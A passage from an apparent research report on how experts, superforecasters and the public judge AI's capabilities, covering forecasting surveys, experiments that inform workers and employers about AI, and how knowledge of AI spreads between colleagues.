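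These experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Industry leaders had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), while the average expert saw only a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would resemble the panel's scenario of rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' warnings. It also reports that the experts disagreed a great deal with one another, so any summary of their views combines very different opinions.

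The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a more recent round, from April and May 2026, with forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

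These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. Experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with half of that chance falling before 2050, which implies a 40% chance by 2050. They put a quarter of the chance before 2039 and three quarters before 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate questions.

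The panel's date of 2050 and the Anthropic staff's date of 2030 could both be right. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good tax adviser or events planner at much of their work. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030, which comes closer to contradicting the panel. But they were talking about jobs at one company, many of them technical, while the panel was talking about all desk jobs.

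Other questions in the same round allow a direct comparison between experts, superforecasters and the public. Two used METR's time horizon, the length of the longest software tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. In another, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity.

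| Median forecast, or average for importance | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Importance of AI by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

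The public expected the slowest progress on both time-horizon questions, and its rating of AI's importance barely changed in nine months. The superforecasters, who are not AI specialists as a group, changed their views most. They now expect AI to be able to do eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts do, so people evidently don't have to work in the field to expect this early.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of AI by a Stanford University institute, used earlier LEAP rounds and found a similar pattern. Public and expert forecasts of AI's capabilities agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts also predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public predicted 10%. These last forecasts are about adoption. The share was 6.3% in May 2026,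 so it is too early to say which group will be closer.

The widest gaps between experts and the public in the *AI Index* have little to do with AI's capabilities. For example, 73% of experts but only 23% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 5,410 adults in 2024 alongside 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. The experts view the prospect of AI more favorably, but conference speakers have also chosen to spend their careers on it.

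In the same survey, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Together with the LEAP forecasts, this means the public expects slower progress than experts do but more job losses. A pollster who used fear of job losses to measure how capable people think AI is would therefore wrongly conclude that the public rates AI as more capable than experts do.

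### How their forecasts have turned out

AI forecasts that can now be checked give some idea of how far to trust specialists and superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the specialists were closer, though both groups had thought it unlikely.

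The time-horizon forecasts went out of date even faster. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best AI system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, this result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only about 20 minutes short of the experts' median. Anyone who had worked with Mythos beforehand would have had an obvious advantage on this question.

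In another case the public's forecast was better than the experts'. In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. Stanford HAI reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and the public gave a higher one. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with the help of AI. This doesn't show that the public understood AI better, because people who don't know how hard these problems are may assume that computers are good at maths, and events that experts give a 20% chance should happen one time in five.

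All three forecasts underestimated AI, which gives some support to people who expect more from it, including Anthropic's staff. The support is limited because surprising successes attract attention, while a forecast that overestimated what AI would do by 2025 would be easier to overlook. Also, nobody appears to have scored the past forecasts of Anthropic's staff.

Specialists have also overestimated how useful AI would be. Before METR's 2025 trial, machine-learning specialists overestimated how much AI would help the programmers by about as much as economists did. Knowing how the technology worked didn't make them better at predicting what it would do for someone working on a real project. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right that AI will soon be capable of a Nobel-level discovery and still be wrong about how much of other people's work it will take over.

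## What happens when experts tell people or show them

Specialists expect more of AI than the public does, and the simplest way to narrow that gap would be to tell people what specialists know. A labour ministry could, for instance, publish a list of the tasks AI can do in each occupation. This approach is based on the assumption that people disagree with experts mainly because they lack facts, which scholars of science communication call the deficit model. Most of them use the term critically.

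Their main objection is that people weigh what experts tell them against what they already know and against the experts' record. The sociologist Brian Wynne's best-known example comes from 1986, when rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. The government restricted sheep sales there, and scientists expected the problem to pass within about three weeks. They had based this on how caesium behaves in clay, but the hill soils were peaty, and on some farms the problem lasted for years. Farmers who doubted the scientists' later advice had good reason to, and a leaflet explaining radiation would not have changed that.

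According to the deficit model, facts from experts correct people's beliefs, and people then act differently or view the technology more favourably. Experiments on AI and automation mostly find that such facts do correct beliefs, though often only slightly. They provide much weaker evidence that behaviour changes as a result.

### Telling Danish workers what ChatGPT could do

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2024), tested both predictions in Denmark. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they invited about 100,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. About 18,000 completed the survey. The experiment within it had four steps:

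1. Each worker saw six typical tasks from their occupation and said, for each one, whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needed without any loss of quality.
2. A random group of about 6,000 then saw expert answers next to their own, with a short explanation of each. Another 6,000 or so saw only a summary of their own answers.
3. Both groups said on which tasks ChatGPT could halve their own working time, and on which they planned to use it in the next two weeks.
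4. Two weeks later, about 4,000 people from the two groups answered again and reported which tasks they had actually used ChatGPT for.

To produce the expert answers, the researchers had a GPT model rate the tasks, using a method from earlier research, and then rated all 66 tasks themselves. The two sets of ratings agreed on every task, and specialists in Denmark also checked them. The answers described GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

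Seeing the expert answers narrowed the gap between workers' beliefs and the experts' by 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates imply that the information changed a worker's belief about their own tasks by:

Effect = −0.021 − 0.149 × (worker's first answer − experts' answer)

Each answer is the share of the six tasks on which ChatGPT could halve the time. If a journalist says one task and the experts say three, the journalist's first answer is 0.33 below the experts'. The information raises the later answer by about 0.03, which is less than a fifth of one task. A journalist who already agreed with the experts would end up about 0.02 lower. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may think technology experts are too optimistic about ChatGPT.

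Between 55% and 85% of the effect remained two weeks later, so workers were not just repeating a number they had read a minute earlier. But those who had seen the expert answers were no more likely to have used ChatGPT.

This result rules out a large effect on use, but not a small one. Among workers who saw no expert answers, use depended only weakly on belief. Workers who thought ChatGPT could save a lot of time on all six tasks would typically use it for a share of their tasks only about 10 percentage points higher than similar workers who thought it could do so on none. Closing 15% of a gap in belief should therefore raise use by one or two points at most, which is less than the estimate's margin of error of nearly four points.

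The survey also found that workers who had tried ChatGPT thought it could halve their time on 32.6% of their tasks, while those who had never used it said 30.6%. Users were more certain of their answers. Because workers chose for themselves whether to try ChatGPT, this comparison can't establish whether trying it changed anyone's beliefs. But a year after ChatGPT came out, non-users had formed much the same overall estimate as users.

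### What stopped workers from using it

Many workers said that ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on a task but that they did not plan to use it for that task. When the researchers asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% said they feared losing their job to ChatGPT or becoming dependent on it.

The obstacles varied by occupation. Restrictions held back 61% of the financial advisers who gave reasons but only 5% of the teachers, while 66% of the teachers said they needed training. These teachers may not have known how to use the tool well, even though anyone can type a question into it. Some may also have simply been reluctant to try it.

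Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. The gap was still 12 points between men and women with similar tasks in the same workplace. Women thought ChatGPT could halve the time on 37% of an average worker's tasks and men said 38%, so different beliefs about ChatGPT don't explain the gap. Women were more likely than men to say they needed training.

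At first, the expert answers changed women's beliefs more than men's, closing 22% of the gap for women and 9% for men. After two weeks, the effect was between 8% and 9% for both. Offering written help didn't solve the problem either. In an earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard report that 55% of participants signed up for a sheet on how to use ChatGPT in their own job, but only 18% eventually clicked on it. Men were more likely than women to sign up, although women more often said they needed training.

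The expert answers are now out of date because today's models can do far more than GPT-3.5. Some answers may have been too low even for the best tools of the time. About 7% of the workers paid for ChatGPT Plus, which gave them a stronger model, so some who rated ChatGPT more highly than the experts did may have been right about the model they used.

### Employers, who can act on what they learn

Unlike many Danish employees, the people who run a firm can usually decide for themselves whether to use AI at work. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, and analysed answers from 1,736 firms. They asked the advisers what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations a machine could already do by itself, a measure known as automatability.

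The researchers then divided the firms at random into four groups. Firms in one group saw only their own answers. The other three groups also saw estimates from a research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. All the firms then answered again.

| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Employers who first guessed lower | Average rise among those shown all four estimates |
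|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Employers who saw only their own answers hardly changed them. Those who saw estimates for advisers and auditors also raised their answers for clerks and assistants, so they applied what they had learned to jobs the estimates didn't cover.

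The table makes employers look more ignorant than they may be. Nobody can guess above 100%, so almost any answer about tax clerks counts as too low. The institute also counts tasks that ordinary accounting software can do, and it treats every core task as equally frequent. Some employers said they still hired clerks because clients want personal explanations and confidentiality. An employer could reasonably think this part of the job is hard to automate, even though the institute's list gives it no weight.

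The new information made employers more optimistic about their firms. It raised expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and expected profit growth by 2.6, but expected wage growth by only 0.3. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points from about 71%, and the share planning further staff training rose by about 5 points from 76%. Plans to hire and dismiss staff did not clearly change, and neither did the number of firms that advertised a vacancy in the following months.

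Brüll and colleagues also compared regular AI users with other employers. After seeing the estimates, regular users planned somewhat fewer dismissals but also less hiring. The others barely changed their staffing plans, but their revenue and profit expectations appeared to rise more than the regular users' did. Most differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Because the comparison covered plans and financial expectations, it doesn't show whether using AI had given employers better estimates to begin with.

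Plans are easier to change than behaviour, but one experiment followed firms long enough to observe both. According to its registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), some German firms learned in June 2024 about studies showing that generative AI had raised productivity, and others learned how many firms in their industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that this information led the firms to believe AI had more potential. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

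That result helps explain the Danish one. Information may lead people to use AI when they are free to act on it and have more than two weeks to do it. The registered trial *Making Workers AI Ready* examines the role of permission more directly by combining positive information about AI's capabilities with a clear statement that workers are allowed to use it. If information raises use only among workers who also receive that statement, lack of permission is probably the main obstacle.

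### Telling people that a machine could do their job

Researchers were telling workers about automation before ChatGPT existed. In May and June 2022, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner asked 3,012 employed Germans what share of their occupation's core tasks a machine could do (*Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, 2023). They compared the answers with the same German institute's estimates, which at the time reflected 2019 technology.

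Two-thirds of the workers guessed too low, a fifth guessed too high, and only 11% came within five percentage points. In occupations where machines could do less than half the core tasks, the median guess was 20% and the median estimate was 25%. In the more automatable occupations, the median guess was 30% and the median estimate was 75%. Guesses were similar even though the jobs differed greatly, so people evidently don't learn from doing a job how much of it a machine could do.

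A random half of the workers then saw the institute's figure for their own occupation. They became slightly more concerned about their future at work and more likely to expect their job to change. In the more automatable occupations, workers' stated chance of taking a substantial training course within two years rose by 4.6 points from 37.6%, but it didn't change in the less automatable ones. As in Denmark, the information changed what people said about their future more than what they did. Workers who had seen the figure were no more likely than the rest to ask for information about training courses and how to pay for them.

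Information can also make people less worried without telling them anything about what machines can do. For *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024), Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 working or job-seeking adults in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment. The researchers told one random group about a study of several countries that found industrial robots had not reduced total employment. This lowered concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that persisted in a follow-up survey. Telling another group that robots had reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment made little difference, probably because about 90% already expected automation to affect some groups more than others.

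Participants in that experiment did not learn whether robots could do more or less than they had thought. Arntz and colleagues also found that people drew different conclusions about policy from the same reassuring fact, depending on what they already believed.

Expert estimates of how many jobs AI will replace differ widely, so anyone informing the public has to choose which to quote. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, told one group that generative AI would replace 14% of current jobs and another that it would replace 47%, both figures taken from earlier expert studies. A person who moved from 10% to 40% after hearing the higher figure would have responded to expert information, but whether their belief became more accurate depends on which study was right. Claims about what AI can do now are a better subject for such experiments because researchers can check them.

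### Who does the telling

AI companies know the most about their newest models, but in Anthropic's Public Record survey, only 15% of Americans trusted them to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 19% trusted state and local government, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, and 43% independent experts.

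These figures are indirect evidence about whom people would believe. Someone might refuse to let a drug company set safety rules and still accept its list of a drug's side effects. People may also trust a company on some claims and not others. When an AI company says its product can do a lawyer's work, listeners can see that it profits if they believe it. They have less reason to doubt the same company when it admits that the product invents court cases.

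The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day, both at work and in their personal lives, trusted every institution more than other people did, including AI companies. Company announcements may therefore persuade these heavy users most easily, although they need the announcements least.

Independent experts seem to be better messengers, but fewer than half of Americans trusted even them. Some also depend on AI companies for early access to new models. The German experiments used estimates from a public research institute, which may be one reason employers took them seriously. None of the experiments described so far attributed the same facts to different sources. A researcher could attribute a true statement about AI to its developer for some people and to a university for others, then compare how much each group's beliefs changed.

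### Hearing about rare events and living through them

Even a trusted and accurate expert may give people a different impression of AI than they would get by using it. Psychologists have found that people give rare events more weight when they read about them than when they learn from experience. This difference is called the description–experience gap, and Hertwig and Erev reviewed the research on it in 2009.

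In an experiment by Hertwig, Erev and two colleagues, people chose between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of 32, which is worth slightly more on average (3.2). When people read these odds, 48% chose the risky option. Others had to learn the odds by drawing from two unlabelled decks as often as they liked, and only 20% of them chose the risky option.

Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically drew about 15 cards, seven or eight from each deck. Someone who draws seven times from the risky deck has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the 32. People also tend to give more weight to their latest draws, which makes an earlier rare event easy to forget. Later experiments have mostly found the same gap, though often smaller.

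Suppose one in 50 of a chatbot's answers contains a serious error. A person who reads this may fixate on the errors and avoid the chatbot. A person who asks it 20 questions has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no such error, and may conclude that the chatbot is safe to rely on. Newspapers also report rare successes, such as an AI system proving a famous theorem, but most users never give one a problem of that kind. On this account, people who only hear about AI should overestimate how often it fails badly or does something extraordinary, and people who only use it should underestimate both.

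This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. People in the card experiments always saw what they had drawn, but chatbot users often fail to notice errors, so they could underestimate how often errors happen even more. And people who read about the gamble saw exact odds, which news stories about AI rarely give. Someone who reads that a lawyer filed invented citations, for example, doesn't find out how many other lawyers used the same tool without trouble.

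Information about an AI system's accuracy had only a limited effect in one experiment, where the system advised people whether the answer to each question was over or under 21. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compared people who received this information with people who didn't. Afterwards, the two groups gave nearly the same estimate of the system's overall accuracy (68% and 67%). The informed group had a better idea of how accurate particular kinds of recommendation were, but used the advice in much the same way as the other group.

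If being told about AI and using it lead to opposite mistakes about rare events, combining the two could work better than either alone. An expert could tell new users how often a tool fails, then give them examples that include failures at that rate. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI.

### Demonstrations and guided practice

Seaman Knapp, who organised some of the first farm demonstrations in Texas in the early 1900s, used to say that people may doubt what they hear, and even what they see, but not what they do themselves. American farm advisers adopted his methods, which helped new crops and techniques spread. Demonstrations and guided practice could do something similar for AI, since they show people what it can do without requiring them to find good tasks on their own.

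One weakness of demonstrations is that the demonstrator chooses the task. A farmer could walk around a demonstration field and see the bad rows as well as the good ones, but an audience watching an AI agent build a website in ten minutes doesn't see the attempts that failed in rehearsal. One impressive success can also mislead people about what else the system can do. A demonstration would be more honest if the demonstrator took tasks from the audience, let people guess the results beforehand, and showed the failures.

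Guided practice gives people some of the same control. The SAP programmers and the undergraduates described earlier seem to have learned about AI from tasks researchers set, but neither study compared practice with telling people the same things. In North Carolina, training came with access to Copilot, so nobody can separate their effects.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, came closer to isolating the effect of training because everyone had the same AI tool. Some employees had to use AI together in pairs, following a fixed procedure, and they produced fewer and worse documents than employees who used it as they liked. Others received training that presented AI as a partner in thinking, and the best documents from this group were better than the best from the comparison group.

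In the same experiment, employees who received the help became more positive about AI during the session than the others did, but further checks suggest that the help probably didn't cause this. Some groups took part in the morning and others in the afternoon, and people dropped out at different rates, which may explain the difference. The feedback forms that companies hand out after a workshop could therefore be misleading, because participants may feel better about AI for reasons unrelated to the teaching.

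The truck maker Scania has tested training separately from access. *GenAI at work*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, describes a trial that compared three groups of employees over about six months in late 2024 and early 2025. One group had no access to ChatGPT, another had access only, and a third had access and structured training. Comparing the second and third groups shows what training adds for people who can already try the tool.

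*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro et al., 2026), a registered trial, should add more results on training. It tests reminders and training for employees who have access to AI but haven't made it part of their work. These employees learn least from hands-on use, and most studies of volunteers miss them. The trial plans to measure how many take up AI, whether they keep using it and how well they use it, so it may not show what they come to believe about it.

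No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to be told what AI can do, watch a demonstration or practise with guidance, and then compared how accurate their beliefs became. That includes trials with government officials, who may have to write rules for systems they have never used.

Such a trial would not be expensive. Researchers could choose 20 tasks, some that a current AI system does well and some that it does badly, and ask people which are which. Beforehand, a quarter of the participants would read a summary by experts, a quarter would watch a demonstration, a quarter would practise for an hour with an instructor, and the rest would do none of these. If scores typically varied by about three tasks from person to person, about 140 people per group would give a four in five chance of detecting an average difference of one task between any two groups. Some of the 20 tasks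 should be ones that no group had covered, to test whether people had learned anything beyond the examples. Repeating the test three months later would show whether the knowledge lasted.

### Warnings from insiders

Most people will never take part in a workshop, but many read warnings from people who work with AI. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay telling people outside the industry that AI had advanced much further than they realised. The essay spread widely online, but no study appears to have measured what readers believed about AI before and after reading it. View counts don't show whether readers changed their minds, since people share essays they already agree with or want to mock.

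The closest evidence comes from an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. They randomly assigned people to read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast (abstract posted by UC Merced, 2025). Those who read the earlier dates became slightly more worried, but their views on government help for workers barely changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Most people also kept their views about when automation would affect them.

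This suggests that a warning with a close date isn't enough to change many minds. Shumer's essay might have persuaded more people, because it described what he had seen AI do, and people often find first-hand accounts more convincing than forecasts. But he sells AI, so readers could have suspected him of exaggerating, and the essay might have persuaded fewer. The experiment is also more than two years old, and a claim that AI will soon transform work may sound more plausible to people who have since watched colleagues use it.

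Researchers could still measure how Shumer's essay changes the views of people who haven't yet read it. They could use the method from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material like the news features and reports they might find online, and then answered again. Half the participants could read the essay and half an article of the same length on another subject. The questions should cover what AI can do today as well as how frightening it is.

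## Whether users pass their understanding on to others

About half of American adults use chatbots, so nearly everyone must know somebody who does. If users told the people around them what AI does well and what it gets wrong, that understanding could reach many people who never use chatbots.

Sociologists described people passing on ideas in this way long before AI. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues studied how voters in an Ohio county made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election, and suggested that ideas often reach people through other people rather than directly from radio or newspapers. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld developed this "two-step flow" in *Personal Influence*, their 1955 study of women in Decatur, Illinois. Ideas go from the media to opinion leaders, who follow a subject more closely than their friends do, and then to everyone else. These leaders need not be powerful. In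 Decatur, women mostly took advice on shopping and fashion from others much like themselves.

An office's opinion leader on AI might be a payroll clerk who tries every new model. Colleagues can learn about AI from the clerk only if the clerk talks about it and is right. A clerk who decides after one silly error that AI can't handle numbers may discourage the whole office from using it.

### What colleagues learn from one another

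*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines which Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent, between January and April 2026. It uses company records of who used the tool and who worked with whom to compare engineers whose colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks with engineers whose colleagues had not. The odds of trying it in a given week were 82% higher if an engineer's own manager had used it, and 216% higher if more than a quarter of the people who shared the same manager's manager had. If 2% of engineers without such colleagues tried it in some week, odds 216% higher would mean about 6%.

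Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that first use spread mainly through social networks. But people under the same senior manager also share projects and instructions, so a manager telling everyone to try the tool would produce the same pattern. Comparing engineers within the same broad division and week removes only part of this problem. Colleagues' use also predicted continued use less strongly than first use (66% higher odds, compared with 216%). The records cover only who opened a tool and don't include what anyone concluded about it.

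Evidence from random assignment gives less support. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, workers were randomly chosen to receive Copilot, so the number of their colleagues who had it was also partly random. Colleagues' access clearly predicted a worker's own use in only one of three analyses. But the experiment could have missed a real effect, because even in the teams with the most licences, an average of only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had one.

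Interviews offer better evidence that colleagues pass on knowledge as well as habits. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used AI at work every week, in fields such as law, marketing and software. One software engineer learned at a team meeting that Copilot could write unit tests, which check small parts of a program. "It hadn't occurred to me to do that," the engineer said. A copywriter said that a team learns a tool's weaknesses much faster if several people try it and compare notes. In *Beyond Training* (2025), six of ten workers learned to use an AI tool mainly from colleagues, and one learned a useful instruction by seeing a colleague make a mistake in a group chat. These samples are too small to show how common such exchanges are.

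Using AI might even increase the number of people a worker talks to. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports this result from a field experiment. It suggests that AI frees up time for working with others and makes its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. But if colleagues ask a tax specialist more questions about tax, they won't necessarily learn that AI helped with the answers.

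### Keeping quiet about AI

Many workers don't tell their colleagues that they use AI. In a 2025 survey by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% of over 1,000 American workers said they had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement (Fortune, 2025). Among top executives, the figure was 53.4%. HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'* covers a survey of more than 1,500 British workers, a third of whom did not tell their bosses or senior colleagues about their AI use. Only 13% discussed it openly with senior staff.

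Workers may be hiding their use of AI less often. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that in WalkMe's next survey, of 2,037 workers, the share who admitted passing off AI's work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. Workers may have become more open, or they may no longer think of AI's help as something to admit. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting also fell, from 45.2% to 28.3%. Colleagues may take those who still pretend for opinion leaders.

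People who hide their AI use have some reason to. In an experiment reported in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 961 American office workers evaluated identical pieces of writing. Those who learned that the writer had used AI rated the writer as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation. Atlassian, like WalkMe, sells workplace software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the experiment's design makes the result hard to dismiss.

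Fear of judgement seems to matter most to younger workers. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that 45% of employees hide their AI use. Those aged 18 to 28 typically worried that others would judge them or think they were cutting corners, while older workers more often saw no need to mention it. Xia and colleagues heard both kinds of reason. A trainee solicitor avoided the subject because older colleagues looked down on AI, and a cybersecurity engineer kept quiet because the company's AI policy was still in draft. A data analyst would have loved to explain how AI had helped, but nobody asked.

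Xia and colleagues found that others took pride in removing the signs of AI from their work, which they saw as proof of their own expertise. One man used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said. She had seen AI solve a real problem from her job, but she learned nothing about AI from it.

If careful users stay quiet, their colleagues will hear about AI mostly from enthusiasts. In a survey covered by Fortune (2024), 30% of staff were very vocal supporters of AI. Among those who used it secretly, about 74% did not talk about their use or did not encourage others, and the other 26% would share only if asked. These figures are two years old, but the imbalance is likely to last as long as enthusiasts have less to lose than other people by admitting they use AI.

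Hidden use also distorts what people conclude from the AI work they do recognise. Suppose a manager reads 40 reports that staff wrote with AI, and 10 are clumsy. The manager spots AI in eight of the clumsy reports but only two of the 30 good ones. Eight of the ten reports the manager recognises as AI work are clumsy, so AI seems to write badly 80% of the time, when the true figure is 25%. A bid writer in Xia and colleagues' study may have made this mistake. She could tell when colleagues had pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and she told them that AI was "just not at that level yet". She may have been right about bids in the winter of 2024–25, but the examples she recognised were probably the worst.

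### Giving the sender the credit

People could still learn from AI's work without any conversation if they suspected that AI had helped write what they read. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) tested whether people suspect this. In November 2024, 647 Americans each imagined receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was either a thank-you note from a close friend, an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, and the researchers edited them only slightly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, gave each group different information, and asked everyone to rate Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

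| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as those who believed Alex had written every word. They credited Alex for good writing that AI had produced.

The third group's ratings suggest how strongly readers suspected AI once someone had raised the possibility. If they averaged the impression they would have had of a human writer and the one they would have had of an AI user, weighted by the chance p that AI wrote the email, then:

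p = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks. The comparison is not quite fair, since participants had done so on an average of only 2.25 of those 14 days (16%), often perhaps just to correct a sentence. An estimate of one chance in five that AI had written a whole email may therefore have been reasonable in 2024. The readers who never thought of AI are more telling, because people normally open their email without being prompted to think of it.

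There is little evidence about friends and family, but some comes from the same study. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used AI for messages, but that only 34% of the people close to them had. Zhu and Molnar think people are especially naive about their own circle. But the participants came from an online panel, so they may have used AI more than their friends did and known it. Either way, many people evidently don't think of those closest to them as AI users they could ask.

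### Who hears first

Even when people talk, the news may not reach everyone equally. In 1970, Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed the knowledge-gap hypothesis, which holds that when the media cover a subject more, better-educated people learn about it faster, so the gap between them and others grows. For example, if the share of graduates who know a fact rises from 30% to 60%, while the share of others rises from 20% to 35%, the gap widens from 10 percentage points to 25. Better-educated people tend to read more easily, know more to begin with, and have more acquaintances who discuss the subject. One of the original examples was the belief that people would reach the moon, which spread faster among better-educated Americans between 1949 and 1965.

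To test the hypothesis on AI, researchers would have to ask people with different levels of education what AI can do, and ask again later. The available data are mostly about use. Zhu and Molnar's participants with professional or doctoral degrees used chatbots on an average of 3.5 days out of 14, compared with 3.3 for those without a college degree, but they used them to write messages on 3.0 days, compared with 1.5. These averages are rough because only 24 people had such degrees, but education was also weakly linked to AI-written messages across the whole sample. Similarly, participants from households earning over $100,000 used AI to write messages about 50% more often than those from households earning under $50,000, although the two groups' overall use was nearly the same.

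Chatbot use among Americans varies more by age. Adults under 30 are nearly three times as likely to use chatbots as those 65 and over. Younger workers could teach their older colleagues, but they are also the most afraid of being judged for using AI.

AI use also differs greatly between occupations, but almost all of them have some users who could teach others. Henseke found some users even in the fifth of European occupations where AI could do the least. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that American workers use AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half do. People doing very similar work therefore differ in whether they use it. A bookkeeper who has never tried AI may sit beside a colleague who uses it every day, and what the bookkeeper learns about it will depend largely on whether the colleague mentions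 it.

Unequal use fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that knowledge is unequal. The Danish workers gave almost the same estimate of how many tasks ChatGPT could speed up, whether or not they had tried it. A gap could still open as AI improves if non-users keep their old impressions. The two-step flow could widen that gap if, as in Decatur, people mostly take advice from others like themselves.

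### The smoke-filled room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even if many people privately noticed how capable AI had become, this would not be enough for them to act on it together. He based the argument on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968.

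Participants filled in a questionnaire while the experimenters let white smoke into the room through a vent. When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke within four minutes, according to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico. Only 12% of the groups of three had reported it by then, and only three of the eight groups ever did. If each member of a group had acted as people did alone, at least one of the three would have reported it within four minutes 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, only 10% of participants reported it.

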